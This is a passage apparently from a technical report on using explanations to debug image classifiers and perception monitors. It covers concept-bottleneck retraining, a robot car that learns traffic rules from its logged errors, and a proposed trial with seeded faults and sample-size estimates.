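A readable explanation can lead to a repair with a measured effect if the classifier uses the concepts that the explanation names. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) worked with classifiers that first score an image for concepts and then calculate the label from those scores. An expert reviews the concepts and removes unsuitable ones, such as "beach" in a bird classifier.

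Removing a concept may not be enough. Another concept, perhaps "sand-coloured", may carry much of the same information, or the classifier may have relied so heavily on "beach" that it performs badly without it. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the classifier with a weight for each photograph. A second program estimates η, the probability that a combination of concept scores and label comes from a copy of the data with the labels shuffled at random. The weight is

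u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 90 of them photographed on water, and 100 landbirds, 10 of them on water. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the data but would make up 25% after shuffling, so η = 25 / (25 + 45) = 0.36 and each photograph gets a weight of 0.56. Waterbirds on land are 5% of the data, so each photograph gets a weight of 5. Both groups of waterbirds now have a total weight of 50, and water no longer indicates a waterbird.

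The method also alters some photographs to weaken the link further. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26% over the original classifier. The tests used image collections with known spurious correlations, so they are better evidence that the method can repair known faults than that it helps people discover new ones. A similar edit to a monitor's triples would change the monitor but not the perception system it checks.

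### The robot car that learned rules from its errors

Gilpin also tried to use explanations to repair faults automatically. She tested this with a small robot car that drove past red, yellow and green traffic cones in a basement. Each sequence of cones represented a changing traffic light. The car's log recorded unexpected sequences, such as "red appeared after green". A program then classified each error as an isolated exception or a pattern that justified a new rule.

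To qualify for a new rule, an error had to occur more than once, and its description had to have a neutral or positive sentiment score. Gilpin used an existing program that scores text from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and assumed that descriptions of dangerous events would score below zero. If an error qualified, the rule learner looked for a word such as "before", "after" or "because" and split the text around it. "Red appeared after green" became the triple (red, after, green), and the learner added a rule in AIR that accepted this sequence.

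She tested 15 sequences three times each, for 45 runs in total. Five sequences were normal, five had errors that should count as exceptions, and five had repeated errors that should lead to a rule. The program added rules only for the repeated errors, as intended. Most of the descriptions had a score of zero, so repetition probably separated the cases more than sentiment did.

The sentiment scores are a poor measure of danger. "I saw a yellow light and nothing good happened" scores 3, while the same sentence with "nothing bad happened" scores −3. The program evidently reacts to "good" and "bad" and ignores "nothing". "I saw a car run a red light" and "I saw another car" both score zero.

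Gilpin recognised the risk that if the car repeatedly observes ambulances passing red lights, it could learn that passing a red light is acceptable. The sentence about running a red light contains none of the words that the rule learner looks for, so it would not produce a rule. "The car kept moving after red" could produce one because it contains "after". A safe rule would also need to specify that the vehicle is an emergency vehicle, but the program does not use that context.

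Repetition can also come from a fault. If the camera never detects yellow cones, the log will repeatedly show red after green, and the program will add a rule that accepts the sequence. The monitor would then stop flagging this evidence of a broken camera.

The printed rule also attaches the description "ERROR red appeared after green" to the verdict "compliant", so a justification based on it would present an error as a reason for approval. Its "else" branch gives the verdict "non-compliant" when red does not follow green, so the rule, taken literally, rejects the learned policy's normal sequence of green, yellow and red.

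Gilpin concluded that a real vehicle would need a person to verify the rules. That person should see the observations behind each proposed rule and a list of the earlier verdicts the rule would change. Rerunning her 24 driving situations with the rule added would produce part of that list.

### A trial with seeded faults

A trial could settle whether justifications help by giving engineers perception systems with known faults and randomly assigning them to five groups. All would receive the photographs, the detector's output and the monitor's facts and rules. The groups would differ in what else they received:

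1. nothing;
2. an alarm that identifies the suspicious object but gives no reason;
3. the alarm with an irrelevant justification, taken from another scene;
4. the alarm with the real triple-based justification and its derivation;
5. the alarm with phrases that describe influential features inside the classifier.

Comparing the real justification with the alarm alone would measure how much giving a reason helps. A further comparison with the irrelevant justification would show whether the content matters or whether any text makes people look harder.

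The seeded faults should include all six sources of the tall-cone alarm, with different objects so that participants cannot learn the answers. Some classifiers should also rely on a spurious signal, which the researchers would confirm with the test that Adebayo and colleagues used. Other systems should have no seeded fault, because otherwise an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would look successful. Including a trained detector's own mistakes would show whether the results extend beyond artificial errors. The researchers should not tell participants which faults to expect.

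Each debugging task needs its own measure:

| Task | Measure |
|---|---|
| Notice | share of wrong outputs found, and share of correct outputs rejected |
| Locate | share of participants who choose the faulty component |
| Name the cause | share who identify the seeded cause |
| Choose a repair | share who choose a change that removes the fault |
| Check | share who detect that a proposed repair fails or causes new errors |

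The researchers should also record the time spent and how convincing people found each explanation, to compare the ratings with performance. They could prepare about ten repairs for each fault and test them all on new images beforehand, to avoid retraining a network for every participant.

Some repairs add photographs, and extra data can improve a classifier even if the engineer misunderstood the fault. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) controls for this with a "random teacher", which accepts or discards generated images at random. The trial could likewise compare each chosen set of photographs with a random set of the same size.

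Suppose half the people with a bare alarm locate the faulty component, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. With one fault per person, a standard calculation (80% power, 5% significance) gives about 90 people per group, or 450 in total. If each person looked for several faults, fewer people would be needed, but results from the same person would not be independent.

The researchers should analyse each kind of fault separately, since an average over all the faults could hide opposite effects. A justification might help people find false facts and bad rules but make them worse at recognising when a classifier relies on a spurious signal, because a sensible sentence about cones draws their attention away from the network.
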